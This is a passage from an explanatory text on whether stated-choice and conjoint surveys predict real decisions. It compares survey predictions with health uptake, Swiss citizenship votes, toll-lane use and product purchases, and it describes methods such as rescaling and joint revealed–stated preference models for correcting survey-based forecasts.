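### When the real choice is another survey question

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found much higher accuracy. In *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues report that their best model correctly predicted 93.6% of choices about influenza vaccination and 97.1% of choices about colorectal cancer screening. ISPOR, the professional society whose journal published the study, announced in a press release that such experiments can predict real-world healthcare choices (*Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World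 Healthcare Decisions?*, 2019).

The benchmark was each respondent's answer to another survey question, not their behaviour. This question came after the first eight of 16 choice tasks. It described the vaccination or screening programme as it existed in the Netherlands and asked whether they would take part. The information matched the official leaflet and invitation, but respondents did not have to act on their answers. The paper calls both the choice tasks and this question "explicitly hypothetical" and presents the test as a minimum requirement for predicting real decisions.

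The researchers compared four models and randomly assigned people to different numbers of options per task. The influenza results here come from the 418 people who saw two vaccines and a "no vaccination" option in each task. When asked about the real programme, 61.2% of them said they would have the vaccine.

| Model | Predicted uptake | Average probability of the answer each person gave |
|---|---|---|
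| Same part-worths and scale for everybody | 56.8% | 51.5% |
| Scale varies with personal characteristics | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Part-worths vary with them too | 58.4% | 81.7% |
| Each person also has their own tendency to decline | 61.7% | 93.6% |

The last column, which the study reports as the share of correct predictions, is the average probability the model gave to the choices people actually made. An ordinary hit rate would give full credit whenever that probability was above 50%. The simplest model gives everybody the same 56.8% chance of vaccination, since everybody answered the same question about the same vaccine. Its hit rate would be 61.2%, but its average probability is 51.5%.

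The improvement to 81.7% came from letting preferences vary with respondents' characteristics. Two of the most important were their general attitude to vaccination and whether they had been vaccinated the year before. The final improvement came from estimating each person's tendency to choose "no vaccination" in the other tasks. A person who declines most vaccines in a survey will probably decline the next one in the same survey, so this partly measures consistency, as held-out tasks do. For screening, 92.9% of the corresponding group said they would take part, so predicting "yes" for everybody would already have been right that often.

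Choices in medical records seem much harder to predict than answers to a survey question. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, the model in the 2019 study identified 25 of the 33 people who said they would decline colorectal screening, a specificity of 76%. Huls and de Bekker-Grob (2022) compared predictions about the same kind of screening with records of who took part, and the model identified only 3 of the 48 people who declined, or 6%. For influenza, specificity was 94% against the survey question and 76% against records. The samples differed, and the 2022 model did not include each person's own tendency to decline, so the switch from survey answers to records may not explain the whole gap.

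Zhang and colleagues nevertheless counted the 2019 study as a comparison with real decisions, which raises their average specificity. Counting it this way also weakens their finding that specificity was higher for the most complex model in the table above than for the alternatives. Only three sets of predictions used that model, all from the same research team, and two of the three were tested against the survey question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that something else about the team's studies may explain their success.

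### Trade-offs are harder to test than acceptance

When everyone receives the same offer, researchers can easily measure sensitivity and specificity, but they learn little about part-worths. If every patient is offered the same vaccine, researchers cannot observe whether fewer side effects would have persuaded more people to accept it. A model that captures each person's general attitude could predict acceptance perfectly even if its trade-offs were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the 14 studies tested whether the trade-offs between attributes matched real ones.

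Choices between several real options come closer. Salampessy and co-authors (2022) asked Dutch patients to choose between hospitals for cataract or breast cancer surgery, then used insurance claims to see where they went. The model predicted that 53.6% of cataract patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 34.4% did. It predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose the highest-quality hospital, but only 21.7% did. Most breast cancer patients went to nearby hospitals instead. Patients may have overstated how far they would travel for better care, or they may not have known which hospital was better before they took the survey. If they didn't know, their answers could have been truthful, and publishing quality ratings might have changed where they went.

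Errors do not always favour the more admirable or ambitious option. In Singapore, Ozdemir and co-authors (2024) found that their models underestimated how many women would choose an epidural during childbirth. The predictions matched 60% to 71% of actual choices, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues discuss the possibility that people who are calm when they answer a survey misjudge what they will want when they are in pain or afraid. A binding survey would not necessarily correct this, because people would still be choosing in advance.

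The survey can also change the decision it is meant to predict. Ryan and Watson (2009) surveyed women at a British family planning clinic, who then saw a doctor and could have a chlamydia test. Of the 111 women in the comparison, 107 had the test, including 19 who the model predicted would decline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weighing up the test in the survey may have prepared some of them to accept it. If so, a model that correctly predicted respondents' behaviour could still overestimate how many women would have the test without taking the survey.

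### Asking separately whether people would buy

Low specificity means that models predict acceptance for too many people who refuse, so one remedy is to ask about refusal more carefully. In the dual-response format, the respondent first chooses the best product without a "none" option, and then says whether they would actually buy it.

Dual response gives the analyst more information about people who rarely buy. If someone picks "none" in eight of ten ordinary tasks, only two of their answers show which product they prefer. With dual response, all ten answers show a preference, and the analyst still learns that the person would have bought only twice.

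Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that people consider their budget when answering the second question but not the first. Someone may prefer a $2,000 laptop to a $900 one but be unable to afford it. Their model, which treats affordability separately from preference, extracted 30% more statistical information from the dual-response answers than a standard model did from single responses. They also found that the standard model overestimated the prices competing firms would settle on.

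In *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*, Wlömert and Eggers surveyed 2,679 music consumers before the launch of a new streaming service. They used four designs: an ordinary survey, an incentive-aligned survey, a dual-response survey, and one that combined incentive alignment with dual response. Five months after the launch, they contacted the same people and compared the surveys' predictions with who had adopted the service.

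Incentive alignment and dual response each predicted adoption better than the ordinary survey, but combining them did not improve predictions further. Both may correct the same tendency of respondents to say yes too readily, leaving little for the second method to fix. The combined survey did produce the most realistic estimates of willingness to pay, so Wlömert and Eggers recommend it when a firm can make choices binding. Other firms could still use dual response, which only requires a second question.

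However, dual response does not guarantee high specificity. The hepatitis B survey used a version of it, in which parents chose between two situations and then rated how certain they were to vaccinate in the one they chose. The model still identified only 6 of the 39 parents who refused.

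## Tests against votes, toll roads and later demand

Follow-up studies in health reveal little about trade-offs, because everyone usually receives the same offer. To check them, researchers need real decisions about options that differ in known ways. Swiss voters made thousands of such decisions before 2004, in referendums that some municipalities held on whether individual immigrants should become citizens.

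### Votes on citizenship

Each voter received a leaflet with a short description of every applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration. Voters then accepted or rejected each applicant separately in a secret ballot, and applicants with more yes votes than no votes became citizens. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared these votes with a survey of 1,979 people drawn at random from the voting-age population of the same municipalities.

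The votes are an unusually good benchmark because researchers know from the leaflets what information voters had. With sales data, researchers often cannot tell whether buyers chose a product for its price, its packaging or an advertisement.

Respondents completed ten tasks about hypothetical applicants described by the same attributes as the real applicants. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs, which showed one or two applicants at a time, described in a paragraph or a table. Respondents accepted or rejected each applicant in four of the designs and had to choose one of two applicants in the fifth. For each design, the researchers estimated how much each attribute changed the chance of rejection and compared this with its effect on the real votes.

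Country of origin mattered most in the real votes. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands, while sex and age made almost no difference. The table shows how closely the surveys matched the 21 effects. The last column compares the rejection rates each survey implies for the actual applicants with those implied by the real-vote effects.

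| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 |
| Two in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 |
| One in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 |
| One in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 |
| University sample, two in a table, must choose one | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 |

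Most of the true effects were close to zero, which makes an average error of 2 points less impressive. Guessing that no attribute mattered would have given an average error of at least 3 points. The best design's more impressive result was that it reproduced the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav origin almost exactly, even though the survey took place in 2014, more than ten years after the last votes, and respondents had reason to hide prejudice. The gap may have mattered little, since other surveys suggest that attitudes to immigration in these municipalities stayed fairly stable.

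The design that describes an applicant in a single paragraph looks most like the real leaflet, yet people who saw it showed no significant penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think these respondents were less engaged. In that group, 72% accepted every applicant they saw, versus 56% of those who compared two applicants in a table. Respondents who accept everyone shrink the measured effect of every attribute. People who saw two applicants also spent about 60% more time on the tasks, without complaining more about the survey's length or difficulty.

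Even the best design predicted that voters would reject only 21% of applicants, when they actually rejected 37%. A politician could have used the survey to learn which applicants faced the most prejudice, but not to predict who would become a citizen. If 55% of voters opposed an applicant and the survey's estimate was 16 points too low, it would put opposition at 39% and wrongly predict approval.

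The last row of the table comes from a later experiment with students and staff at a university in Zurich. They penalized German applicants by 10 points compared with Dutch ones, but did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Asking the same questions of the wrong population therefore led to a very different conclusion.

A survey can fail to predict behavior even when it questions the people who make the real decisions. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 did so. Employers had invited applicants with Turkish names to the next stage 7 percentage points less often than applicants with German names, but in the survey the difference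 was close to zero.

Recruiters may not want to admit to illegal discrimination, but that cannot explain the survey's second error. In the survey, recruiters invited university dropouts 5 points less often than people who had never enrolled, but the real applications showed no such penalty. The survey's predictions were no more accurate among recruiters who answered slowly, or among those who seemed less concerned with making a good impression.

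The German survey came fairly close to the overall invitation rate, with 59% against 54% for the real applications, but it got the effects of attributes wrong. The best Swiss design got those effects right but missed the overall rate. Möller and Petzold describe the results of such tests as highly heterogeneous in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, so neither study should be treated as typical.

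### What drivers pay to save time

Governments decide whether to build roads partly by estimating the value of time, which is how much travellers would pay to save an hour. In a logit model, the value of time is the utility lost per minute of travel divided by the utility lost per dollar, times 60. In one model of survey answers about California's State Route 91, each minute lowers utility by 0.104 and each dollar by 0.497, which makes an hour worth about $12.55.

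The value of time is a marginal willingness to pay. In the steak and salmon experiments, hypothetical choices overstated how many people would buy but measured marginal willingness to pay without significant bias. Toll-road surveys, however, have badly understated the value of time, whereas hypothetical choices usually overstate willingness to pay.

Brownstone and Small (2004), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, review studies of two motorways in southern California where drivers could pay to use faster lanes beside the free ones. Two of the studies compared real choices with survey answers from some or most of the same drivers:

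| Road | Value of an hour in real choices | Value of an hour in survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| State Route 91, Orange County | $20 | $9 |
| Interstate 15, San Diego (drivers with a toll tag) | $40 | $16 |

These figures are medians. In 2003, Brownstone and several co-authors had published a similarly high estimate of $30 an hour, based on other real choices on Interstate 15. Planners who used the survey values would greatly underestimate the benefits of reducing congestion. If a new road saved drivers a million hours a year, planners would value that time at $9 million using the State Route 91 survey and $20 million using real choices.

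The State Route 91 survey answers came from only 81 people, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Drivers who pay the toll also get a more predictable journey. The Interstate 15 comparison did not separate predictability from speed, so part of the $40 may be what drivers paid to avoid the risk of a long delay. The State Route 91 model did separate them, and the value from its survey answers was still less than half the value from actual choices.

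One explanation Brownstone and Small suggest is that drivers may plan to take the free lanes, but leave home late and then have to pay for the fast ones. They would probably not allow for such mistakes when answering a survey.

The other explanation is that drivers overestimate how much time they save. When researchers asked, drivers typically gave a figure about twice the actual saving. Suppose a driver pays $4 to save 10 minutes but believes the saving is 20. An analyst who knows the true saving concludes that the driver values time at $24 an hour or more. In a survey, the same driver would pay $4 for a stated saving of 20 minutes but not for 10, which implies a value of only $12 to $24. The driver's preferences are the same in both cases. Planners would still need the higher value, because they measure actual time savings.

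The evidence for this explanation is weak. The more drivers exaggerated the time saving, the more likely they were to use the toll lanes, but allowing for this did not change the value of time estimated from their real choices. A later study that tested the explanation directly could not confirm it.

### Waiting in a laboratory

Krčál, Staněk and colleagues (2019), in *Real consequences matters*, ruled out both explanations by giving two groups identical choices. They asked 309 students in Brno whether they would go home at the end of a session or stay for about 30 or 60 minutes in return for money. Each student answered 80 such questions. For half the students, the researchers drew one question at random and carried out the answer, so anyone who had chosen to stay in that question had to do so. The others knew they could leave regardless of their answers.

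The hypothetical group valued an hour at 124 Czech crowns on average, about 71% of the real group's 173. Lateness and misjudged travel times cannot explain this gap, because nobody was travelling and the questions stated the waiting times.

The gap was largest among students whose evening plans would suffer. Krčál and colleagues counted students as constrained if waiting would make them miss part of a planned activity and they would also have to tell someone they would be late. Their model gives these values for a fixed 30-minute wait:

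| Evening plans | Real choices | Hypothetical choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting would not disrupt plans | 130 crowns an hour | 99 crowns an hour | 30 crowns |
| Waiting would disrupt plans | 240 crowns an hour | 160 crowns an hour | 80 crowns |

Students in the hypothetical group seem not to have thought through how a delay would affect them, even though everyone had just answered questions about their plans for the evening. Paying some of them a fixed fee to think carefully did not help. Constrained students who scored higher on a test of mental speed gave hypothetical answers closer to the real ones, perhaps because they found it easier to work out the consequences. Other researchers found no bias in a similar experiment with a delay of only 15 minutes, which makes sense if the bias comes mainly from disrupted plans.

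Hypothetical bias can go in either direction, perhaps because people give too little weight to costs they will not bear. A steak buyer in a hypothetical survey may overstate what they would pay because they don't have to give up the money, while a driver may understate what they would pay to be on time because they don't have to explain to a manager why they are late.

However, surveys do not always understate the value of time. Haghani and colleagues describe an Australian study in which the survey estimate was close to the real value for car travel but significantly too high for public transport. A planner therefore can't correct the bias by doubling every survey estimate.

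### Forecasts made before launch

The best-known early forecast from a logit model concerned the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway that was under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. McFadden's team fitted a model to the trips that people were already making, predicted how they would travel to work once BART was running, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. ACCESS Magazine (2002) gives the results:

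| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 points too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 points too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 points too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 points too low |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%, so McFadden's was much more accurate. But the average error across the four rows was 2 points, so the error of 0.1 points for BART was partly luck. McFadden acknowledged in Access Magazine that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and therefore underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus.

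The model also predicted too many bus riders and too few people driving alone. A logit model would tend to make these errors if BART attracted more of its passengers from buses than from cars, as in the red-bus problem.

The BART forecast is evidence that a logit model can predict demand for something new, but McFadden used data on real trips, so it doesn't test how well survey answers predict demand. He has since argued that asking people about well-structured hypothetical choices can greatly improve forecasts of demand for new products.

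Market researchers more often cite Courtyard by Marriott, a hotel chain that Marriott designed in the 1980s using conjoint analysis. The chain's success shows that the method can help design a product, but it is weak evidence that the method predicts accurately. Marriott built the kind of hotel that the research supported, so nobody knows how well a different design would have done.

### Electric cars

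Demand for electric cars has been harder to predict. According to *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion* (2017), earlier stated-choice studies overestimated the market shares of electric and other alternative-fuel vehicles. But Jensen et al. (2015) found that typical choice models underestimate long-run demand. They combined a choice model with a diffusion model, which describes how a new product spreads, and predicted slow growth at first and faster growth later.

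Both findings can be true of the same survey, because its forecast can be far too high at first and too low later. Suppose respondents' answers imply a 30% share for electric cars. If unfamiliarity lowers the utility of an electric car by 2 units when the cars first go on sale, the logit formula gives an actual share of 5%. When this loss shrinks to 1 unit, the share rises to 14%. If electric cars later become normal and their utility rises to 0.5 units above its level in the survey, the share reaches 41%.

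Part of the error may also come from inputs the survey could not provide. A forecast of electric-car sales depends on assumptions about future prices, driving range and charging points. If batteries become cheaper than the forecaster expected, sales may exceed the forecast even if respondents described their preferences accurately. To test the survey itself, a researcher would have to rerun the forecast with the prices and ranges buyers actually faced. *Electric vehicle forecasts*, a review that compares predictions with actual figures, notes that learning from past forecasts is difficult because their methods, data and assumptions vary so much.

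### When preferences change

Experience with a product can also change what people want. In a Danish study, 196 people answered the same choice tasks before and after using an electric car for three months. *Sample-based longitudinal discrete choice experiments* (Keller, Schlereth and Hinz, 2021) reports that people chose the electric car half as often after the trial, although their opinion of how it drove had improved. They may have discovered drawbacks that were hard to imagine beforehand. A survey of people who have never used a product can therefore measure their current preferences accurately but predict their later preferences poorly.

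Keller and colleagues measured preferences for electric cars over more than six years and found that they rose and fell unpredictably, so a firm could not have relied on extending the trend from its last two surveys. Surveying new people gave similar results to surveying the same people again, which makes updating a forecast cheaper. Keller and colleagues also describe a study of four product categories in which preferences were more likely to shift for products with rapid technological change and short life cycles.

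Preferences can change quickly even when the product is familiar. Araña and León (2013) predicted the market shares of products that differed in their makers' social responsibility, then compared them with actual shares in a real market. The predicted and actual shares were statistically similar in the first month, but the actual shares later followed patterns that the survey model did not predict. Araña and León attribute the difference to the lack of opportunities to learn and adapt in a survey, rather than to the choices being hypothetical. If they are right, making the survey choices binding would not have fixed the problem.

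How accurate a forecast appears therefore depends partly on when researchers check it. After only the first month of sales, Araña and León's predictions would have looked accurate, but an electric-car forecast might have looked inaccurate.

Predictions should be easier when people already know the activity well. *External Validity of Inferred Attribute Non-Attendance* (Mohr and Whitehead, 2023) cites a study of climbers before and after a popular climbing area in Texas closed. The study found some evidence that climbers made as many trips after the closure as they had said they would. The climbers were predicting their own trips rather than choosing among described options, so the study is only indirect evidence about stated-choice experiments. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In a study of beach visits that Haghani and colleagues describe, survey answers gave reliable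 estimates of how strongly visits respond to changes in cost, but biased estimates of the number of trips.

### Why results differ between fields

Haghani and colleagues compiled tests of hypothetical bias from four fields and found very different results:

| Field | Studies | Result | Usual benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer research | 18 | Strong evidence of bias in 11 | Binding purchases |
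| Health | 10 | Little or no bias in 7 | Real decisions by the same people |
| Transport | 14 | Significant bias in all but 2 | Values of time from real trips or laboratory choices |
| Environment | 15 | Mixed | Binding donations |

Health studies find less bias than transport studies, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two fields also use different methods, and some of these differences make it easier for a health study to find no bias. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that people answer more honestly about medicine than about commuting.

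Health researchers often check whether a model predicts who accepts an offer, and a model can do well on this measure simply because most people accept. Transport researchers more often compare values of time, which a high acceptance rate does not inflate. Some of their results might have looked better if they had checked only whether a survey correctly identified most of the drivers who use toll lanes.

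Health studies can also pass a test that ignores errors in scale. Mark and Swait (2004) compared survey answers with doctors' actual prescriptions for alcoholism and found that the part-worths matched apart from scale. Haghani and colleagues class the study as having negligible bias. That label is reasonable for trade-offs, but the predicted shares of each medicine could still be wrong.

The results may also depend on whether the same people make both the hypothetical and the real choices. They did in all ten health studies, while most transport studies compared different groups. In one environmental experiment, the bias was smaller when the same people made both kinds of choice, although the meta-analyses of willingness to pay conflict on this point.

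The two transport studies that found no significant bias are also not fully independent. Haghani and Majid Sarvi wrote both, about the routes people take when evacuating a building, and used the same survey data. Neither study involved money, so they are weak evidence about whether surveys can predict how people respond to tolls or fares.

Differences in method could explain much of the contrast between health and the other fields, but they cannot easily explain why the direction of the bias changes. Krčál and colleagues compared hypothetical choices with binding ones and found that people understated the value of their time. Consumer researchers who make the same kind of comparison usually find that people overstate what they would pay. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the subject of the choice as well.

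Researchers would need to apply the same measures in every field to separate the effect of the subject from that of the method. In the Swiss study, the same answers were accurate about the effects of attributes but 16 points off on the rejection rate, so whether the study counts as a success for stated-choice experiments depends on the measure used.

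## Correcting survey models with market data

When a survey model predicts the wrong market shares, a firm may be able to correct it rather than discard it. The simplest correction changes a single number and needs only a few recorded shares, while the most thorough one needs records of individual purchases.

### Rescaling the part-worths

An analyst can multiply all the part-worths by the same number, which changes their scale, or size relative to random error. In an earlier example, a survey model predicted shares of 51%, 31% and 19% for three products, but the actual shares were 67%, 24% and 9% because the buyers' scale was twice as large. An analyst who tries different scales against these sales figures will find that doubling the part-worths reproduces all three shares.

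Rescaling can mislead if something else caused the error. In another earlier example, the actual shares were 30%, 43% and 26% because 40% of shops didn't stock the most popular product. A model with one set of part-worths predicts the largest share for that product at any positive scale. The best-fitting scale is about 0.12, which gives shares of 35%, 33% and 31%. The firm might wrongly conclude that buyers hardly care about differences between the products, including their prices.

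Orme and Heft needed no rescaling for their grocery survey, but few analysts check whether they need it. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, report that analysts rarely adjust the scale, although doing so is easy. Many say they have no suitable market data, for example because the product is new. As a substitute, Hauser and colleagues asked respondents to make another, more realistic choice three weeks after the survey.

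Their survey was about smartwatches that differed in colour, shape, band and price. Some respondents saw text with simple pictures, while others saw realistic images from several angles. Some respondents in each group also had a one-in-500 chance of receiving a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, based on their answers. In the later task, people chose among 12 watches or none. The final sample was 1,044 people. The table gives the scale for each version, relative to the text survey without incentives:

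| Survey | Scale in the survey tasks | Scale in the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Text, incentive | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Realistic images, no incentive | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Realistic images, incentive | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The cheapest survey's scale fell by 65% from its own tasks to the later choice, compared with 29% for the survey with both improvements. It had the highest scale in its own tasks, so an analyst who looked only at those might have thought it produced the best data. People may answer text questions consistently by following a simple rule that they abandon when choosing a watch more carefully. The two improvements together also raised the hit rate in the later choice from 24% to 39%, compared with 8% for guessing.

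Hauser and colleagues then simulated a market in which one firm launches a silver watch and a second firm must choose between silver and gold. About two-thirds of respondents preferred silver. The simulation kept the part-worths in the same proportions and changed only the scale. It gave these profits for the second firm, in dollars per potential customer and ignoring costs:

| Scale | Second firm sells silver | Second firm sells gold |
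|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 112.6 | 106.6 |
| 0.8 | 72.7 | 81.2 |

When the scale is high, small price differences sway many buyers. Two firms that both sell silver watches then push each other's prices down, so the second firm earns more by selling gold. Below a scale of about 0.6, price competition is weak enough that the second firm does better with silver, the more popular colour.

If the second firm used the text survey without incentives, it would therefore choose gold based on the survey tasks (scale 1.00) but silver based on the later choice (0.35). With realistic images and incentives, it would still choose gold based on the survey tasks (0.86), but the two colours would be about equally profitable based on the later choice (0.61). If the true scale were 0.8 and the market were 11.9 million watches, wrongly choosing silver would cost the firm about $100 million. For the first firm, silver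 is the better choice at either scale.

However, the later choice was still a survey task, not a sale. It also offered 12 watches instead of three, which may have made people choose more erratically. The experiment is good evidence that a survey's design can change the estimated scale enough to reverse a decision, but weak evidence about which colour would have made more money in shops.

### Matching the baseline shares

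A firm that knows the current share of every product can add a constant, c, to each product's utility:

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ + cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ + cⱼ)

In a model with one set of part-worths, the analyst can set each product's constant to the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. The corrected model then matches the current shares exactly. A product not yet on sale has no share to match, so the analyst has to guess its constant.

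The constants absorb every cause of the original error, including causes unrelated to preferences. In the example where 40% of shops don't stock the most popular product, the constants lower its utility by about 0.85 relative to the other two. If the firm then improves the product by 1 unit of utility, its share rises from 51% to 74% in the shops that stock it, which brings its share across all shops to 44%. The model with constants predicts 54%, because it treats poor distribution as dislike of the product, which an improvement can overcome.

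A firm that knows how many shops stock each product should therefore include those numbers in the simulation and use constants only to correct the remaining error. In Sawtooth Software's 2016 conference proceedings, David Bakken proposes a related adjustment that uses Bayes' theorem to combine known market shares with the simulated ones. He recommends it for firms that have reliable market share data but lack information about distribution and awareness.

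In *Market Share Constraints and the Loss Function in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Gilbride, Lenk and Brazell (2008) require the final estimates to reproduce known market shares. They treat the shares as a constraint rather than as evidence about preferences, because managers have to decide what counts as the baseline market. Their method adjusts the part-worths by amounts that average zero and vary as little as possible while reproducing the shares. In simulated data and a commercial study, the adjusted estimates matched the baseline shares without systematically distorting the preferences found in the survey.

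The smallest adjustment is sensible if the survey was nearly right, but it may not correct the part-worths that were wrong. For example, if respondents cared less about price in the survey than they do when buying, small changes to the brands' part-worths might match the shares without correcting the error about price. *Reality Check* adds that a model adjusted to fit one set of shares too closely may predict future shares poorly.

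Even a perfect match to the baseline is weak evidence that a model will correctly predict the effect of a change. Imagine that two analysts model the same three products, whose actual shares are 51%, 31% and 19%. The first uses a scale of 1, which gives these shares without any constants. The second uses a scale of 2, which would give 67%, 24% and 9%, and so adds constants of −1, −0.5 and 0 to bring the shares back to the actual ones. The firm then cuts the third product's price by an amount worth 0.5 units of utility at scale 1, and therefore 1 unit at scale 2:

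| Product | Share before the price cut, both models | Share after, scale 1 | Share after, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 45% | 38% |
| Second | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| Third | 19% | 27% | 38% |

The second model predicts a gain more than twice as large for the third product, and that difference could determine whether the price cut is profitable. Both models match the baseline shares perfectly, so the firm can find out which is right only by observing how buyers respond to a change. If it cut the price in a few shops, about 200 purchases would usually be enough to distinguish a share of 27% from one of 38%, provided that nothing else changed and customers were not just stocking up.

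### Fitting survey answers and real choices together

An analyst with records of individual purchases can use them and the survey answers to estimate the same part-worths. The survey's scale is fixed at one and the purchases have their own scale, μ:

Survey answers: P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Purchases: P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

The analyst estimates the part-worths and μ together by maximum likelihood, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities from both sources:

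ln L = Σ ln P(each survey answer) + Σ ln P(each purchase)

Purchase data show how people choose when they have to pay. But if every minivan with a navigation system also has a rear-view camera, the data cannot show which feature buyers wanted. A survey can vary the two features separately and can include features that nobody sells yet.

This model assumes that people make the same trade-offs in both settings. Suppose separate estimates give part-worths of 0.4 for extra storage and −0.02 per euro in the survey, and 0.8 and −0.04 in the purchases. Extra storage is then worth €20 in both, and a μ of 2 reconciles them. If the purchases instead gave 0.8 and −0.02, extra storage would be worth €40 to buyers, and no single value of μ could reconcile the two sources.

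Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that the size of logit part-worths depends on the amount of random error, which many researchers had overlooked. Someone who compares part-worths from two sources without adjusting for scale can therefore mistake a difference in noise for a difference in preferences. To avoid this, the analyst fits the two sources separately, then jointly, and calculates

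LR = 2 × (ln L of the separate models − ln L of the joint model)

With ten part-worths, the separate models have 20 parameters and the joint model has 11, so the joint model imposes nine restrictions. If the trade-offs are the same, LR will exceed 16.9 only about 5% of the time in large samples, so a larger value is evidence that they differ. A smaller value is compatible with equal trade-offs, but there may just be too little data to detect a difference. If the sources pass this test, the analyst can use a similar one to check whether their scales are also equal.

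### Fishing trips and prescriptions

In *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (working paper 1992, journal article 1994), Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams applied these tests to outdoor recreation in Alberta. In each of 16 tasks, 413 people chose between visiting a lake or reservoir, visiting a river or stream, and staying away from the water. The options differed in features such as distance, water quality and how many fish people caught. People in the same sample had also reported making 730 trips to 24 real sites in August 1991.

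The test statistic for equal trade-offs was 0.003, far too small to reject equality, while the statistic for equal scales was 294.83, large enough to reject it decisively. Adamowicz and colleagues concluded that people had similar preferences in both settings and that the models differed mainly in scale.

The evidence for equal trade-offs is weaker than it looks from the first number. That test checked only two restrictions (it had two degrees of freedom), although the joint model has more than 20 part-worths. Survey answers also outnumbered trips by about nine to one. Nearly every part-worth in the joint model is about 4.2 times its value in the survey model, so adding the trips seems to have changed little besides the scale.

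That change still greatly affected the study's estimates of how much people would benefit from a plan to change river flows and build a reservoir. For residents of one area, the estimated benefit per trip was $4.29 using the survey alone, $0.46 using the trips alone and $0.21 using both. For another area, the estimates were $7.96, $3.99 and $5.29.

Scale cancels out when an analyst calculates how much a better feature is worth at a given site, but not when the improvement affects only some of the sites people might visit. If a river is worth 1 unit less than a closer one, the logit formula gives it 27% of trips at a scale of 1 but 2% at a scale of 4, so improving it benefits far fewer trips at the higher scale. A government that used the survey's scale could greatly overestimate the benefits of the improvement, even if the survey had measured every trade-off correctly.

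The alcoholism prescription study mentioned earlier, *Using stated preference and revealed preference modeling to evaluate prescribing decisions* (Mark and Swait, 2004), reached the same result with a joint model. A companion paper, *Using Stated Preference Modeling to Forecast the Effect of Medication Attributes*, describes a survey in which 1,388 addiction specialists chose one of two hypothetical drugs, or neither, in each of four scenarios. The drugs differed in features such as effectiveness, side effects and price.

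Mark and Swait modeled real choices by relating how often doctors prescribed existing drugs to what those doctors thought of them. This is reasonable, since doctors may act on their beliefs about a drug rather than on its true effectiveness. But a doctor who often prescribes a drug may also come to think better of it, which would make perceived effectiveness seem to influence prescribing more than it does.

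In many of the studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed, as in the steak experiment, the bias that remains after adjusting for scale is in opt-in rates and total willingness to pay rather than in trade-offs. A joint model may therefore need a separate constant for the "none" option in each data source, as well as a separate scale. Otherwise, a general tendency to say yes in surveys could distort the other estimates.

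### Minivan buyers

Earlier joint models assumed that average preferences were the same in surveys and in the market, or required survey answers and purchases from the same people, which firms seldom have. In *Reality Check*, Eleanor Feit, Mark Beltramo and Fred Feinberg developed a method for combining survey and purchase data from different groups of people and tested it on minivans.

General Motors had surveyed 199 people who were interested in buying a minivan. In each of 12 tasks, they chose among three minivans that differed in brand, price and styling. The researchers combined the survey answers with 2,356 purchases by other people during the 2004 model year, when 12 minivans were on the market. They set aside another 4,514 purchases to test the model.

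Their model allows the two groups to have different average preferences if they differ in characteristics such as income. Person n's part-worths are

βₙ = β₀ + Δzₙ + νₙ

Here zₙ lists the person's characteristics, Δ gives the effect of each characteristic on each part-worth, and νₙ covers the remaining differences between people. The two sources share β₀ and Δ. The characteristics were income, whether the household had children, and 25 groups of reasons for buying, such as fuel economy or warranty. Of these, the survey recorded only whether the household had children, so the method inferred the others from people's choices and the patterns among buyers.

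The table shows the geometric average of the probabilities that each model gave to people's actual choices. The figures come from a 2008 draft:

| Model | Held-out purchases | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and purchases, with personal characteristics | 11.7% | 37.8% |
| Survey and purchases, without them | 8.6% | 39.1% |
| Survey only | 7.0% | 39.0% |
| Same probabilities for everybody, based on overall shares | 8.4% | 33.4% |

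Giving all 12 minivans an equal chance would have scored 8.3% on the purchases, so the survey-only model did worse than random guessing. The full joint model did much better, and its predictions of survey answers were only slightly worse. *Reality Check*, as published in 2010, also reports that the full joint model predicted held-out purchases better than both the survey-only model and the version without personal characteristics.

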